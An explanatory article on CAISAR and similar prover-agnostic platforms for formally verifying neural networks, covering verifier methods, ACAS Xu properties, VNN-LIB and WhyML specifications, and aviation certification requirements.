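# Prover-agnostic platforms for verifying neural networks: CAISAR and its counterparts

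## What is a prover-agnostic platform for neural network verification?

Neural network verification is the use of mathematical proof to establish that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set, including untested ones. The programs that search for such proofs are called verifiers or provers. Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues counted more than 20 that had appeared, changed or died out in under five years (*CAISAR*, 2022). A prover-agnostic platform lets an engineer state the required behaviour once, in the platform's own language, then translates the statement for several verifiers, runs them and collects their answers. CAISAR, from the French research institute CEA-List, is the main platform of this kind, and DNNV and Vehicle are its closest counterparts. CAISAR's developers have critical systems in mind, where an assessor (the person or body that judges the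 evidence offered for certification) may have to rely on proofs produced by someone else's software.

### Properties and counterexamples

When training ends, a network's weights stop changing, and what remains is a function f. It takes a list of m numbers, x, and returns a list of n numbers, f(x). A property is a precise statement of what f must do for every input in a given set. In the notation of Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the usual form is

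for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

or in words: whenever the input satisfies the precondition P, the output satisfies the postcondition Q. Both are normally linear, which means limits on single numbers ("the third input lies between 0 and 1") or comparisons between them ("the first output exceeds the second").

Testing cannot establish a statement about every x, because even a small region holds more inputs than any test run could cover. Verifiers turn the statement round and look for an input that breaks it:

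there exists x: P(x) and not Q(f(x))

Such an x is a counterexample. The property is true exactly when no counterexample exists, so a verifier can search for one. Finding one disproves the property, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. Proving the property is harder, because the verifier has to rule out counterexamples in the whole region that P describes. CAISAR automatically negates the property when it calls Marabou, one of the verifiers it supports. Users who write their questions directly in VNN-LIB, the common text format for them, have had to negate the property by hand.

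For example, let f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) be a toy network with one input, let P be 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, and let Q be f(x) ≤ 1.5. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so the property holds. If Q were f(x) ≤ 0.5 instead, x = 1 would be a counterexample.

A verifier's verdict is "proved", "refuted" (with a counterexample) or inconclusive, which covers timeouts, crashes and "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" for a false property, so a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property, but there is no limit on how long that may take. Marabou is complete, yet when Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) ran it on a standard set of ten aircraft properties in *The CAISAR Platform*, it had no answer for one after 243 seconds and none for another after 485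 seconds.

Both definitions also depend on whether f is the idealised function or the deployed program. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, whereas a deployed network computes in floating point and rounds at every step. A verifier can therefore be sound for the idealised function and still miss a narrow violation in the deployed program.

### Local robustness and ACAS Xu

Most published work in the field concerns one kind of property, local robustness. Take a classifier f, an input x and a small number ε. The classifier is locally robust at x if

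for all x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

so that no change of size ε or less alters the predicted class. Under the maximum-norm distance, ε caps the change in each separate pixel or measurement. Some definitions are looser and only ask that the outputs stay within some δ of each other. Either way the guarantee covers the neighbourhood of a single input, so an engineer who cares about a thousand test images has a thousand properties to verify. Nor is robustness the same thing as being right, since a network that gives the same wrong label everywhere in the neighbourhood passes. The attraction is that nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. Alberti and colleagues accept that reasoning for images and text, but they also argue that the field has stayed too close to robustness and needs languages in which people can state richer requirements.

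ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, consists of 45 small neural networks that choose the advice given by a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An engineer can write down what each network's five inputs mean: the distance ρ to an intruding aircraft, two angles that describe where the intruder is and which way it is heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network scores five steering advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

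The engineers who designed the avoidance software wrote down properties that these networks should satisfy. Property 1 has the precondition ρ ≥ 55947.691, v_own ≥ 1145 and v_int ≤ 60, in feet and feet per second, and the postcondition that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below 1500. This means that if the intruder is about 17 kilometres away and far slower than the aircraft, the network must not score "clear of conflict" badly. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and closing. Both properties are simple, with P a set of ranges on the five inputs and Q a short condition on the five outputs.

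### How verifiers search

Most of the difficulty comes from the ReLU function, max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A network that uses it is linear in pieces, and each ReLU unit can double the number of pieces. The toy network has two units, but a network with 300 has up to 2^300 combinations of "on" and "off" units. That is far too many to list, and verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid listing them.

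Constraint solvers combine the network's weights, the precondition and the negated postcondition into one system of constraints and look for a solution. Marabou does this with a modified version of the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear problems. It relaxes the ReLU constraints at first and enforces them only when the search requires it.

Abstract interpretation encloses the whole input region in a simple shape, such as a box, and pushes that shape through the network layer by layer. PyRAT, another CEA-List tool, uses boxes, zonotopes (a kind of many-sided solid) and linear bounds, and returns "proved" if the final shape lies entirely within Q.

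Bound propagation with branching computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs. Where these bounds are too loose, it splits the problem in two by assuming that a chosen ReLU unit is on in one half and off in the other. The current tool for this method is α,β-CROWN. *New release of CAISAR, a platform for characterizing AI safety and robustness*, which announces CAISAR's support for the tool, reports that it won the annual verification competition VNN-COMP in 2021 and 2022.

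The toy network shows why the choice matters. Plain boxes put max(0, x) between 0 and 2 and max(0, x − 1) between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 2. That enclosure is correct but too wide to prove f(x) ≤ 1.5, so the result is inconclusive even though the property is true. Splitting on the second unit gives two cases. If the unit is off, x is at most 1 and f(x) = x. If it is on, f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. Neither case exceeds 1.5, which proves the property, but the prover has to solve two subproblems instead of one. Real tools combine the two approaches. PyRAT also splits the input region when there are few inputs, and Marabou uses enclosures to shorten its search.

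### Why users end up rewriting the same property

A verifier needs the network as well as the property. The network is usually supplied in ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange format, to which training frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow can export. An ONNX file describes a graph whose nodes are operators, such as Gemm (a matrix multiplication with an optional added constant) or Relu, and whose edges carry arrays of numbers from one operator to the next. Alberti and colleagues counted 193 operators.

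Verifiers that read the same file format may still interpret a network differently. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of CAISAR and PyRAT, complain that ONNX has no formal semantics. Its documentation defines the convolution operator in a single sentence and, for other operators, refers to the behaviour of NumPy or PyTorch. Strictly speaking, a verifier therefore proves something about f*, the network as exported to ONNX and as its developers understood the operators. A working group in the ONNX community has begun work on a stricter profile for safety-related systems.

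Verifiers also read different subsets of the format. Marabou's parser does not support Concat, an operator that joins arrays, so it rejects any network that contains one. Some tools require the older NNet format, or a file specific to one training framework. The property also has to be translated, because an encoding that suits one solving method may not suit another. Girard-Satabin and colleagues add that even a user who manages several encodings may find the results hard to compare. VNN-LIB, which VNN-COMP uses, removes part of this work, but it has limits. In its original form, for example, a specification can refer to only one network.

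Provers also differ in speed. In the ACAS Xu runs, Marabou proved property 5 in 102 seconds, while PyRAT timed out at 246 seconds. On property 6, PyRAT took 156 seconds and Marabou took 558. A third verifier, nnenum, gave the quickest conclusive verdict on all ten properties, including a counterexample to property 7 that took it 119 seconds and that neither of the others found. Someone who only had to verify ACAS Xu could reasonably use only nnenum, but keeping several tools is useful because a ranking on one model carries over badly to others. For support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, the specialised tool SAVer answered ten robustness questions in 35 to 53 milliseconds each. PyRAT, working on a translation of the same model into network form, gave the same answers but needed around 20 seconds for each. However, SAVer can verify only robustness, and its development seems to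 have stopped.

### The Why3 precedent

Tools for verifying ordinary software also multiplied, and one response was Why3, a platform for proving programs correct. A programmer writes a program in Why3's language, WhyML, and annotates it with preconditions and postconditions. Why3 uses the annotated program to generate logical goals that, if true, imply the program meets its annotations. It adapts each goal to a particular prover, sends it to that prover and collects the results. If one prover fails on a goal, the programmer can try another without changing the annotated program. People have used Why3 on robot navigation algorithms and quantum programs.

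CAISAR extends Why3 to machine learning. Users still write properties in WhyML, to which CAISAR adds networks, vectors and datasets. It also replaces the list of general-purpose provers with one that includes Marabou, PyRAT, nnenum and α,β-CROWN. An alternative was to convert networks into ordinary programs and leave the existing platforms unchanged. Girard-Satabin and colleagues tried something close to this with Frama-C, a verification platform for C, and found that it scaled worse on simple questions about a network's possible outputs than a naive Python tool written for networks.

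Why3 is an imperfect precedent because its automatic provers share SMT-LIB, an input language with a precisely defined meaning, while network verifiers share ONNX, which is defined less precisely. Two verifiers can interpret the same ONNX file differently, and a platform that sends one property to both will then give its user results about two different functions.

### DNNV, CAISAR and Vehicle

Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) described the first of these platforms, DNNV, which had its own small property language, simplified networks, and converted problems into forms that other tools could accept. It supported 13 verifiers. They also compared which benchmarks each verifier could handle on its own and which it could handle only through DNNV. Vehicle instead focuses on linking a proof about a network to a proof about the larger system around it, and is still in development. *Compositional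 Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) extends that link to several interactive theorem provers, programs in which a person builds a proof step by step while the machine checks it.

CAISAR is the work of the AISER team in CEA-List's Software Safety and Security Laboratory, which publishes it under an open-source licence, the LGPL, as recorded in OCaml's *caisar*, its entry in the package registry of the OCaml programming language. The release notes in OCaml's *package caisar* (2025) start in July 2022. The larger releases since then are these:

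| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 July 2022 | First public release |
| 0.2 | 19 June 2023 | Support for α,β-CROWN and nnenum; output in VNN-LIB |
| 1.0 | 8 December 2023 | Vectors, datasets and networks in the property language |
| 2.0 | 19 June 2024 | Properties that involve several networks |
| 3.0 | 10 January 2025 | One-command installation through Nix, a package manager designed for reproducibility |
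| 4.0 | 20 June 2025 | Quantised networks (with low-precision weights); queries and results as JSON |
| 5.0 | 19 December 2025 | Global robustness, over a whole input domain; one option that trades speed against precision in every supported verifier |

The newest version of CAISAR in the OCaml registry is 6.0, which followed 5.0 some time after December 2025. Much of the difference between 0.1 and 5.0 is in language and translation. CAISAR still relies on external verifiers for the proofs. Users install these separately, and CAISAR detects which ones are on the machine.

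## What do certification programmes and assessors ask of such a platform?

CEA-List developed CAISAR as part of Confiance.ai, a French research programme involving large companies that wanted to use AI in critical products. According to its *AI robustness and safety characterization software*, CEA-List also planned to apply the platform to embedded networks in a second programme, DeepGreen. Neither programme certifies products, and assessors work from standards and regulators' guidance, which set requirements for proofs and the software used to produce them.

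### Confiance.ai

Confiance.ai began in January 2021 as the technical part of a French government initiative on securing and certifying AI systems, with a budget of €45 million over four years. According to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024), the founding members were nine companies (Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo) and four research organisations (CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX, which led the programme).

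In *Confiance.ai programme* (2021), a press release for their first annual meeting, the partners said they wanted a shared software environment for designing, validating, qualifying, deploying and maintaining critical products that contain AI. They also expected the European Union's AI Act, then only a proposal, to create a need for technical means of compliance. They started from six use cases, including weld inspection and collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft, the task of ACAS Xu. Their first 20 components and methods included ways to evaluate a network's robustness. Neither press release mentions formal proof, so the partners publicly asked only for trustworthy evidence in general, and CAISAR was one research institute's response.

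In March 2024 the partners opened their methodology and a catalogue of components to outside users. The catalogue has an entry for CAISAR dated May 2024. The programme has since ended. According to IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI*, the European Trustworthy AI Association, which the institute co-founded with industrial companies, now maintains and spreads the results. IRT SystemX has also started a four-year project on trust in generative and hybrid AI, described in its *Industrial and responsible AI*.

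### DeepGreen

DeepGreen is a project on embedded AI, meaning networks that run on a device instead of in a data centre. CEA leads it, and its *Les partenaires du projet DeepGreen lancent la première plateforme open source* (2023) lists 19 partners, including Airbus, Dassault Aviation, EDF, MBDA, Thales and the chip company Kalray. The partners set out to build an open-source platform for optimising networks and deploying them on varied hardware. One of the four stated aims was "trust", which CEA defined as methods for evaluating and qualifying critical functions under the constraints of embedded systems. The platform is now Eclipse Aidge, and the OECD policy database's entry *DeepGreen* (2025) lists the project as active.

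Embedded deployment creates a specific problem for verification. To save memory and energy, engineers quantise a network, storing its numbers with fewer bits. The quantised network g is a different function from the original f, so a proof about f does not automatically apply to g. An engineer can verify g directly, which CAISAR supports. Alternatively, the engineer can prove that the two networks never differ by more than some δ on the permitted inputs, and combine that with a slightly stronger property of f:

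|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ and f(x) ≤ c − δ ⇒ g(x) ≤ c

Alberti and colleagues published an example of such a comparison for two networks with five inputs and δ = 0.125. CAISAR could express the property, but every verifier timed out.

### What is public about CAISAR's industrial use

Alberti and colleagues report that CAISAR has been used in industrial settings "on non-public use-cases", and they name Confiance.ai and DeepGreen as examples. CEA-List lists three applications: ACAS Xu, the MNIST handwritten digits, and a weld-inspection system at Renault. ACAS Xu and MNIST are public benchmarks, so the Renault system is the only named industrial deployment.

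According to IRT SystemX, Renault had a system that used AI to check the welds on vehicle frames and had already established that the idea was feasible. Renault's quality managers were still reluctant to use the system at stations where an operator monitored quality, above all for critical welds. The programme's partners then evaluated the system's robustness, explainability and monitoring. IRT SystemX calls this the first end-to-end evaluation of the programme's method, but its account gives no figures and does not mention CAISAR.

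An outsider therefore cannot find out which property CAISAR verified at Renault, how large the network was, which verifiers ran, or how many queries ended in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. These accounts also do not mention any assessor accepting or rejecting a CAISAR result. Confidentiality is normal in manufacturing and does not suggest that the work failed, but it means that only the developers' statements support the claim of industrial maturity. The results anyone can check come from small public examples, and CEA-List's own researchers write in *Verification of neural networks* that the field's usual benchmarks are far from what industrial users need.

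### The international standard on formal methods

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the international standard on using formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include network verification, to assess robustness. It is the second part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), and its first edition is still current in ISO's catalogue. It is meant for developers who have to assess their own networks.

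Its firmest requirements concern the property. A developer must describe the domain, the set of possible inputs, through clearly defined attributes. To show that a network stays reliable when its inputs are noisy, the developer must also express a stability property, which states how far the output remains the same as the inputs vary. The criterion for judging this property must specify at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the stability expected. It must also cover the whole domain, so a test set is not enough.

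Developers can phrase a stability property as a closed question ("is the variation under this threshold?") or an open one ("what is the largest stable domain?"). Verifiers answer closed questions. To approximate the answer to an open one, an engineer can repeat the query with different values of ε, looking for the largest value for which the proof succeeds, so a single requirement may produce dozens of queries.

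The standard also separates local properties from global ones, which hold for all possible inputs. It gives air-traffic collision avoidance as a field where global properties are practical, because each input has a physical meaning. Its example of a local property is that a picture of a car is still classified as a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. This is awkward to formalise as separate ranges for each pixel, since a rotation changes all the pixels together. An assessor would have to check that the formal version still describes rotations.

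The standard covers solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis (which computes the states a system can get to) and model checking. It recognises the same three outcomes as the verifiers. The rules for stability place no condition on the tool that performs the check. They imply that the record of a check must at least show the domain, the outputs and the property. They also allow comparisons only between networks that perform the same task and face the same criterion on the same domain. A platform that applies one written property to several networks makes that condition easy to meet.

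### Aviation guidance and its draft standard

Aviation regulators want assurance not only about a network's robustness but about the whole process that produced it. The main guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, now in its second issue. Level 1 covers AI that assists a person, and Level 2 covers teams of people and AI.

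The applicant has to define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the network is meant to work, and then verify that the trained model is stable across that domain and robust in adverse conditions. The guidance sets objectives but leaves the applicant to choose and defend a method, such as formal proof, testing or statistical analysis. The applicant also has to document the verification, so a verdict would be weak evidence without a record of the property, the network and the conditions of the run.

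EASA has since begun to turn its approach into rules. It published its proposal NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal, which does not bind applicants until EASA adopts it, contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that EASA drafted in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported a three-month consultation and a plan for a second proposal in 2026, which would add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

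The industry's counterpart is ED-324, also known as ARP6983, a draft process standard from the European standards body EUROCAE and the American body SAE. ActuIA, a French trade outlet, reported in January 2022 that Confiance.ai had signed a memorandum of understanding with EUROCAE. The draft covers the development of aeronautical products that contain machine learning, from requirements through data and training to the finished implementation. The applicant has to connect each requirement on the learned component to the verification that supports it. A property file in a platform such as CAISAR must therefore be traceable to a requirement that an engineer wrote before the proof began. The draft does not select a prover. The main aviation document on whether an assessor may trust a tool is older and is not specific to AI.

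### Tool qualification

That document is DO-330, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and EUROCAE issues as ED-215. It is used with DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. An applicant must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Qualification means producing evidence that the tool is fit for that particular use.

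The effort needed to qualify a tool depends on the harm it could do. A code generator could insert an error into the aircraft's software, whereas a verifier could only miss one that is already there. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A verification tool that only automates its own check normally falls under TQL-5. The applicant then writes down what the tool must do in the project and tests that the installed version does it, without needing the developer's internal records. If the applicant also uses the verdict to drop some other check, such as a set of tests, the level rises to TQL-4 for software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. At that level the evidence must also cover how the developer built the tool, which a research team may never have documented. This matters for neural networks because one reason to want a proof is to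 do less testing.

Property 1 of ACAS Xu, which caps the score for "clear of conflict" at 1500, shows how a platform can miss an error. The network actually produces a normalised score z, and Alberti and colleagues give the constants for converting it back, which round to

score = 373.95 × z + 7.52

so the correct limit in the query is z ≤ (1500 − 7.52) / 373.95, or about 3.99. Suppose that a faulty translator leaves the limit at 1500. The verifier then has to prove z ≤ 1500, which allows real scores of up to about 561,000. Almost any network would pass. The verifier reports "proved" and is correct about the query it received, but a network that violates property 1 would pass too.

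A colleague can review a constant in a query that an engineer writes by hand, but if CAISAR writes the query, the constant comes from software that, like the verifier, could miss an error. The applicant therefore has to justify both tools. CAISAR's translation also relies on parts of Why3 and on its own reading of the ONNX file.

Someone has to translate the properties in any case, and engineers who convert hundreds of limits by hand will make mistakes. A single translator applies the same procedure each time, and an applicant can test it thoroughly once. I expect this benefit to outweigh the work of qualifying the translator for a project with many properties, but not for one with three or four. However, qualification applies to a particular version and use, and CAISAR's major releases have come about six months apart, so an applicant would have to freeze one version or reassess the tool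 after each change.

Developers can check a tool's output instead of qualifying the tool. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA accepts that AI-based tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified", and DO-178C follows the same logic. Running the network is enough to check a counterexample against the original requirement, but not to check a "proved" verdict. A second verifier can catch only errors made by the first. If CAISAR sends both verifiers the faulty limit of 1500, their proofs will be correct but for the wrong statement.

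### Five tests of evidence

The four documents differ in status and purpose, but together they suggest five questions that an assessor could ask about any result from a platform of this kind:

1. Is the property readable? An engineer who knows the aircraft but not the verifier should be able to compare the formal text with the requirement, including its units.
2. Can someone else repeat the run? The record should identify the network, the property, the software versions, the options and the time limits, so that another team can obtain the same verdicts.
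3. Can a second tool confirm the verdict? The confirmation is stronger if the second tool does not depend on the same translation.
4. Can someone check the proof itself? Some verifiers can write a proof certificate, a record that a separate and simpler program can check.
5. Is there a justification for each tool? It should cover the platform as well as the verifier, in the versions that produced the evidence.

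## What can its specification language say that VNN-LIB cannot?

To compare a formal property with an engineer's requirement, an assessor has to read the property's file, which for most network verifiers is written in VNN-LIB. CAISAR's developers built a richer language partly because they found VNN-LIB 1.0 too narrow, but version 2.0, released in December 2025, removes several of the limits they objected to.

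### Property 1 as a VNN-LIB 1.0 query

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, print a short example of the older format. In the same style, ACAS Xu property 1, which caps the score for "clear of conflict" at 1500 when the intruder is distant and slow, looks like this:

```
; Input limits
(assert (>= X0 0.6))
(assert (<= X0 0.6798577687))
(assert (>= X1 -0.5))
(assert (<= X1 0.5))
(assert (>= X2 -0.5))
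(assert (<= X2 0.5))
(assert (>= X3 0.45))
(assert (<= X3 0.5))
(assert (>= X4 -0.5))
(assert (<= X4 -0.45))

; Negated output condition
(assert (>= Y0 3.9911256459))
```

Semicolons mark comments, and each operator comes before its arguments, so `(>= X0 0.6)` means X0 ≥ 0.6. X0 to X4 are the network's five inputs in order: the distance to the intruder, the two angles, the aircraft's own speed and the intruder's speed. Y0 is the first output, the score for "clear of conflict". These names are only a convention. The file also does not identify the network, so the user passes the network to the verifier separately as an ONNX file.

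The numbers come from *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial in CAISAR's manual. They are on the network's rescaled input scale, where 0.6 stands for 55,947.691 feet, 0.45 for 1145 feet per second and −0.45 for 60 feet per second. The other limits are the ends of the inputs' allowed ranges, so the property itself does not restrict the angles.

The last line is the negated property. If some values satisfy every assertion, the query is satisfiable and those values are a counterexample. If none do, the query is unsatisfiable, which proves the property.

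A user who forgets to negate the property can end up with a false proof. Take the toy network f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) again, whose output never exceeds 1 for x between 0 and 2. The property f(x) ≥ 1.5 is false for every input in that range. The query should contain its negation, Y0 < 1.5. If the user writes Y0 ≥ 1.5 instead, the verifier correctly returns "unsatisfiable", and the user takes this as a proof of the property.

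### Conjunctions and disjunctions

VNN-LIB can express more than Alberti and colleagues describe. They present a property as a range for each input and output and, optionally, a requirement that one output be lower than some of the others, with all conditions joined by "and". According to Roy and colleagues, version 1.0 has the same logical connectives as version 2.0, including "or", and queries in VNN-COMP 2025 used disjunctions.

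Negating a property can introduce an "or". A digit classifier is locally robust at an image if the correct label outscores each of the nine others, which is a conjunction of nine comparisons. The negation is a disjunction: at least one of the nine scores at least as high as the correct label. Without "or", the user would need nine queries for one image. Negation removes the "or" from Property 3 of ACAS Xu, which requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score, so it must exceed at least one of the four other scores. The negation is a conjunction of four assertions, from Y0 ≤ Y1 to Y0 ≤ Y4.

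### What version 1.0 leaves out

Version 1.0 has more serious limits outside those conditions. An engineer cannot define a term and reuse it, and there are no quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"). The file states a lower and an upper bound for each input number, so its length grows with the input. Property 1 needs ten bounds, a 784-pixel MNIST image needs 1,568, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 301,056.

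A VNN-LIB query also cannot refer to a dataset. Checking 100 MNIST images requires 100 files, or one very long one, with 156,800 limits on pixel values in total. The files contain these limits but not the permitted change ε. If a pixel has the value 0.5 and ε is 0.375, the file contains only 0.125 and 0.875. An assessor has to work out ε from such pairs, allowing for pixels where the limits stop at 0 or 1.

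Version 1.0 also assumes one network with one input array and one output array, so users merge several networks into a single ONNX file before verification. Roy and colleagues object to this because a verifier can then no longer reuse results from one copy of a network when it analyses another, and because the merged file is not the one that will run in the product.

Their other objections are to the format's foundations. Version 1.0 has no formal grammar, and the developers of different verifiers have implemented incompatible variants. Users cannot declare whether they mean real or floating-point numbers. The format also has no formal semantics, which would define mathematically the problem that each query represents. Without one, nobody can prove that a verifier handles queries correctly, or that a platform such as CAISAR generates the right ones.

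### Writing properties in WhyML

CAISAR's users work in WhyML, where a property is closer to a short program. CAISAR's *(Local) Robustness of MNIST dataset*, another tutorial in the manual, builds up local robustness from small definitions. With some names changed, its core is:

```
type image = vector t

predicate within (d: image) (eps: t) =
  forall k: index. valid_index d k -> .- eps .<= d[k] .<= eps

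predicate robust_at (n: model) (eps: t) (label: int) (img: image) =
  forall other: image.
    has_length other (length img) ->
    valid_image other ->
    within (other - img) eps ->
    advises n other label
```

A predicate is a named condition. `within` holds if every entry of a vector is at most ε in absolute value. `robust_at` holds if the network gives the right label to every valid image that differs from `img` by at most ε in each pixel. The arrow means "implies", `t` is the type of floating-point numbers, and a dot beside an operator marks floating-point arithmetic. The same file also defines `valid_image`, which requires every pixel to lie between 0 and 1, and `advises`, which requires the given label to have the highest score.

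The goal, which is the statement CAISAR tries to prove, then needs only a few lines:

```
goal mnist_robust:
  let n = read_model "MNIST_256_2.onnx" in
  let d = read_dataset "mnist_test.csv" in
  let eps = (0.375:t) in
  CSV.forall_ d (robust_at n eps)
```

`read_model` loads a network from an ONNX file. `read_dataset` loads a table in which each row holds a label followed by the pixel values, and `forall_` extends the property to every row. The tutorial's file has 100 images, but the goal would be the same length for 10,000. If the engineer declares ε as a constant at the top of the file instead, CAISAR's `--define` command-line option can set its value for each run. The engineer can then use the same property file to search for the largest ε for which a proof succeeds.

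Short definitions make mistakes easier to see, including one in the tutorial. The file sets ε to 0.375, which lets each pixel change by more than a third of the range from black to white, but the explanation of the result refers to a perturbation of 1%. That mismatch would be much harder to spot among the pixel limits in 100 VNN-LIB files. However, because the images were bundled together, CAISAR reported "Invalid" for the whole goal and, according to the tutorial, could not identify which images had failed.

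WhyML's types rule out some errors, such as applying a network to a single number. They do not distinguish feet from rescaled units, since both are floating-point numbers. The line `type image = vector t` only gives `vector t` another name, so CAISAR would accept any vector of the right length as an image. The type does not include the length, so the user has to state it with `has_length`. CAISAR cannot handle a "for all" over a vector whose length it cannot work out in advance.

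CAISAR cannot verify everything that WhyML can express. Verifiers only search for one set of values that satisfies a query, so CAISAR has to remove the quantifiers before it calls them. It can easily turn "for all inputs" into a search for a counterexample, and "for all five elements" into five conditions. This fails when "for all" and "there exists" alternate, as in "for every loan applicant whom the network rejects, there is a change of at most ε that would lead it to accept them". A counterexample would be a rejected applicant for whom every such change fails, and the verifier would have to prove another "for all" statement to confirm it. CAISAR's grammar has both `forall` and `exists`, but Alberti and colleagues list formulas that alternate them among those it does not directly support.

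### Several networks and global robustness

The operator `@@` applies a network to a vector, so `n @@ x` is the output of n on x. An engineer can use it as often as necessary within one goal. This makes it possible to state that a quantised network stays close to the original:

```
goal close_enough:
  let f = read_model "original.onnx" in
  let g = read_model "quantised.onnx" in
  let delta = (0.125:t) in
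  forall x. has_length x 5 ->
    (forall k. 0 <= k < 5 -> (0.0:t) .<= x[k] .<= (1.0:t)) ->
    .- delta .<= (f @@ x)[0] .- (g @@ x)[0] .<= delta
```

In words, for every vector of five numbers between 0 and 1, the first outputs of the two networks differ by at most 0.125. The example follows one by Alberti and colleagues, who also feed the output of one network into another by applying a second `@@` to the result of the first. According to CAISAR's announcement of version 2.0, the language could already express properties of several networks before that release, but CAISAR could not translate them into queries. Verifiers may still fail to answer the translated queries. On the composed networks, with an hour for each verifier, nnenum and PyRAT timed out, and Marabou's Python version reported the property as false.

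Version 5.0 added global robustness, which OCaml's release notes describe as a property over a whole input domain. Local robustness fixes one image x and varies its neighbour x′. Global robustness varies both:

for all x, x′ in the domain: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) and f(x′) agree

This property applies the same network twice, so a version 1.0 query cannot express it without a merged file. If "agree" means "receive the same label", the property is false for almost every useful classifier. Suppose the domain contains an image of a cat, an image of a dog, and every image on the straight line between them. The label changes somewhere along that line, and two images on either side of the change can be arbitrarily close together. A workable version has to allow the scores to differ by some δ, or exclude inputs on which the network is not confident. Alberti and colleagues say they still want to integrate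 confidence-based properties.

### Property 1 in the engineer's units

The engineer's version of property 1 has a limit of 1500, but the VNN-LIB query has 3.9911, which is the same limit on the network's own scale: (1500 − 7.5189) / 373.9499. Someone has to do this calculation before writing the VNN-LIB file, which contains only the result. Alberti and colleagues put the conversion into the specification instead. In a simplified form, with shorter constants and without type annotations, their WhyML version is:

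```
let property_1 (i: input)
  requires { has_length i 5 /\ valid_input i }
  requires { i[rho] .>= 55947.691 /\ i[v_own] .>= 1145.0
             /\ i[v_int] .<= 60.0 }
  ensures { result .<= 1500.0 }
= let z = (nn @@ (normalize_input i))[clear_of_conflict] in
  (z .* 373.94992) .+ 7.51888402
```

`requires` introduces a precondition and `ensures` a postcondition. The last two lines rescale the inputs, run the network, take the score for "clear of conflict" and convert it back. An assessor can check the 1500 and the 55,947.691 feet in the specification against the same figures in the original requirement.

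The two constants still have to be right. Suppose the engineer typed a factor 10% too small, 336.55 instead of 373.95. The file would still show the limit of 1500, but a network whose true score reached about 1666 would pass verification. The advantage of the WhyML version is that the factor appears in the file with a name and a purpose, so a reviewer can check it against the training records. The proof covers the network together with the rescaling in the specification, but in the aircraft other software rescales the inputs, so someone must also confirm that this software uses the same constants.

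WhyML does not require explicit conversions. CAISAR's ACAS Xu tutorial used the converted limits, including 3.9911, until the developers rewrote the example with explicit conversions for version 2.0. The real files are also less tidy than the simplified one, because the tutorial writes each constant as the exact value of a 64-bit floating-point number. For example, 0.6 appears as 0.5999999999999999777955 followed by 42 more digits.

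The claim that VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot contain the conversion also needs a qualification. Roy and colleagues state that it has the same arithmetic operations as version 2.0, which include addition and multiplication. An engineer could therefore try replacing the last line of the query with:

```
(assert (>= (+ (* 373.94992 Y0) 7.51888402) 1500.0))
```

Without a formal grammar, there is no guarantee that a particular verifier would accept this line. Each input limit would also need its own formula, because the engineer cannot define the conversion once and reuse it. The ACAS Xu properties in Marabou's public repository contain only converted numbers.

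### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025, and the paper by Roy and colleagues sets out its theory. A version 2.0 file begins with the version number, then declares one or more networks, and then lists the assertions. Leaving out the version line, the comparison between an original and a quantised network becomes:

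```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,5])
  (declare-output Y real [1,5]))

(declare-network g
  (isomorphic-to f)
  (declare-input V real [1,5])
  (declare-output W real [1,5]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (== X[0,0] V[0,0]))
; the same three lines for each of the other four inputs

(assert (or (> (- Y[0,0] W[0,0]) 0.125)
            (< (- Y[0,0] W[0,0]) -0.125)))
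```

The numbers in square brackets give the shape of each array, here one row of five. Each network has its own input variables, so the query needs assertions that make them equal, whereas the WhyML goal applies both networks to x. The last assertion again negates the goal by requiring that the outputs differ by more than 0.125 in either direction.

`isomorphic-to` declares that the two networks have the same graph but may have different weights. For two copies of one network, as in global robustness, the user writes `equal-to`, and both network declarations must then refer to the same model file, not just to files whose networks compute the same function. With either keyword, a verifier can reuse bounds computed for one network when it analyzes the other, which it cannot do with a merged file.

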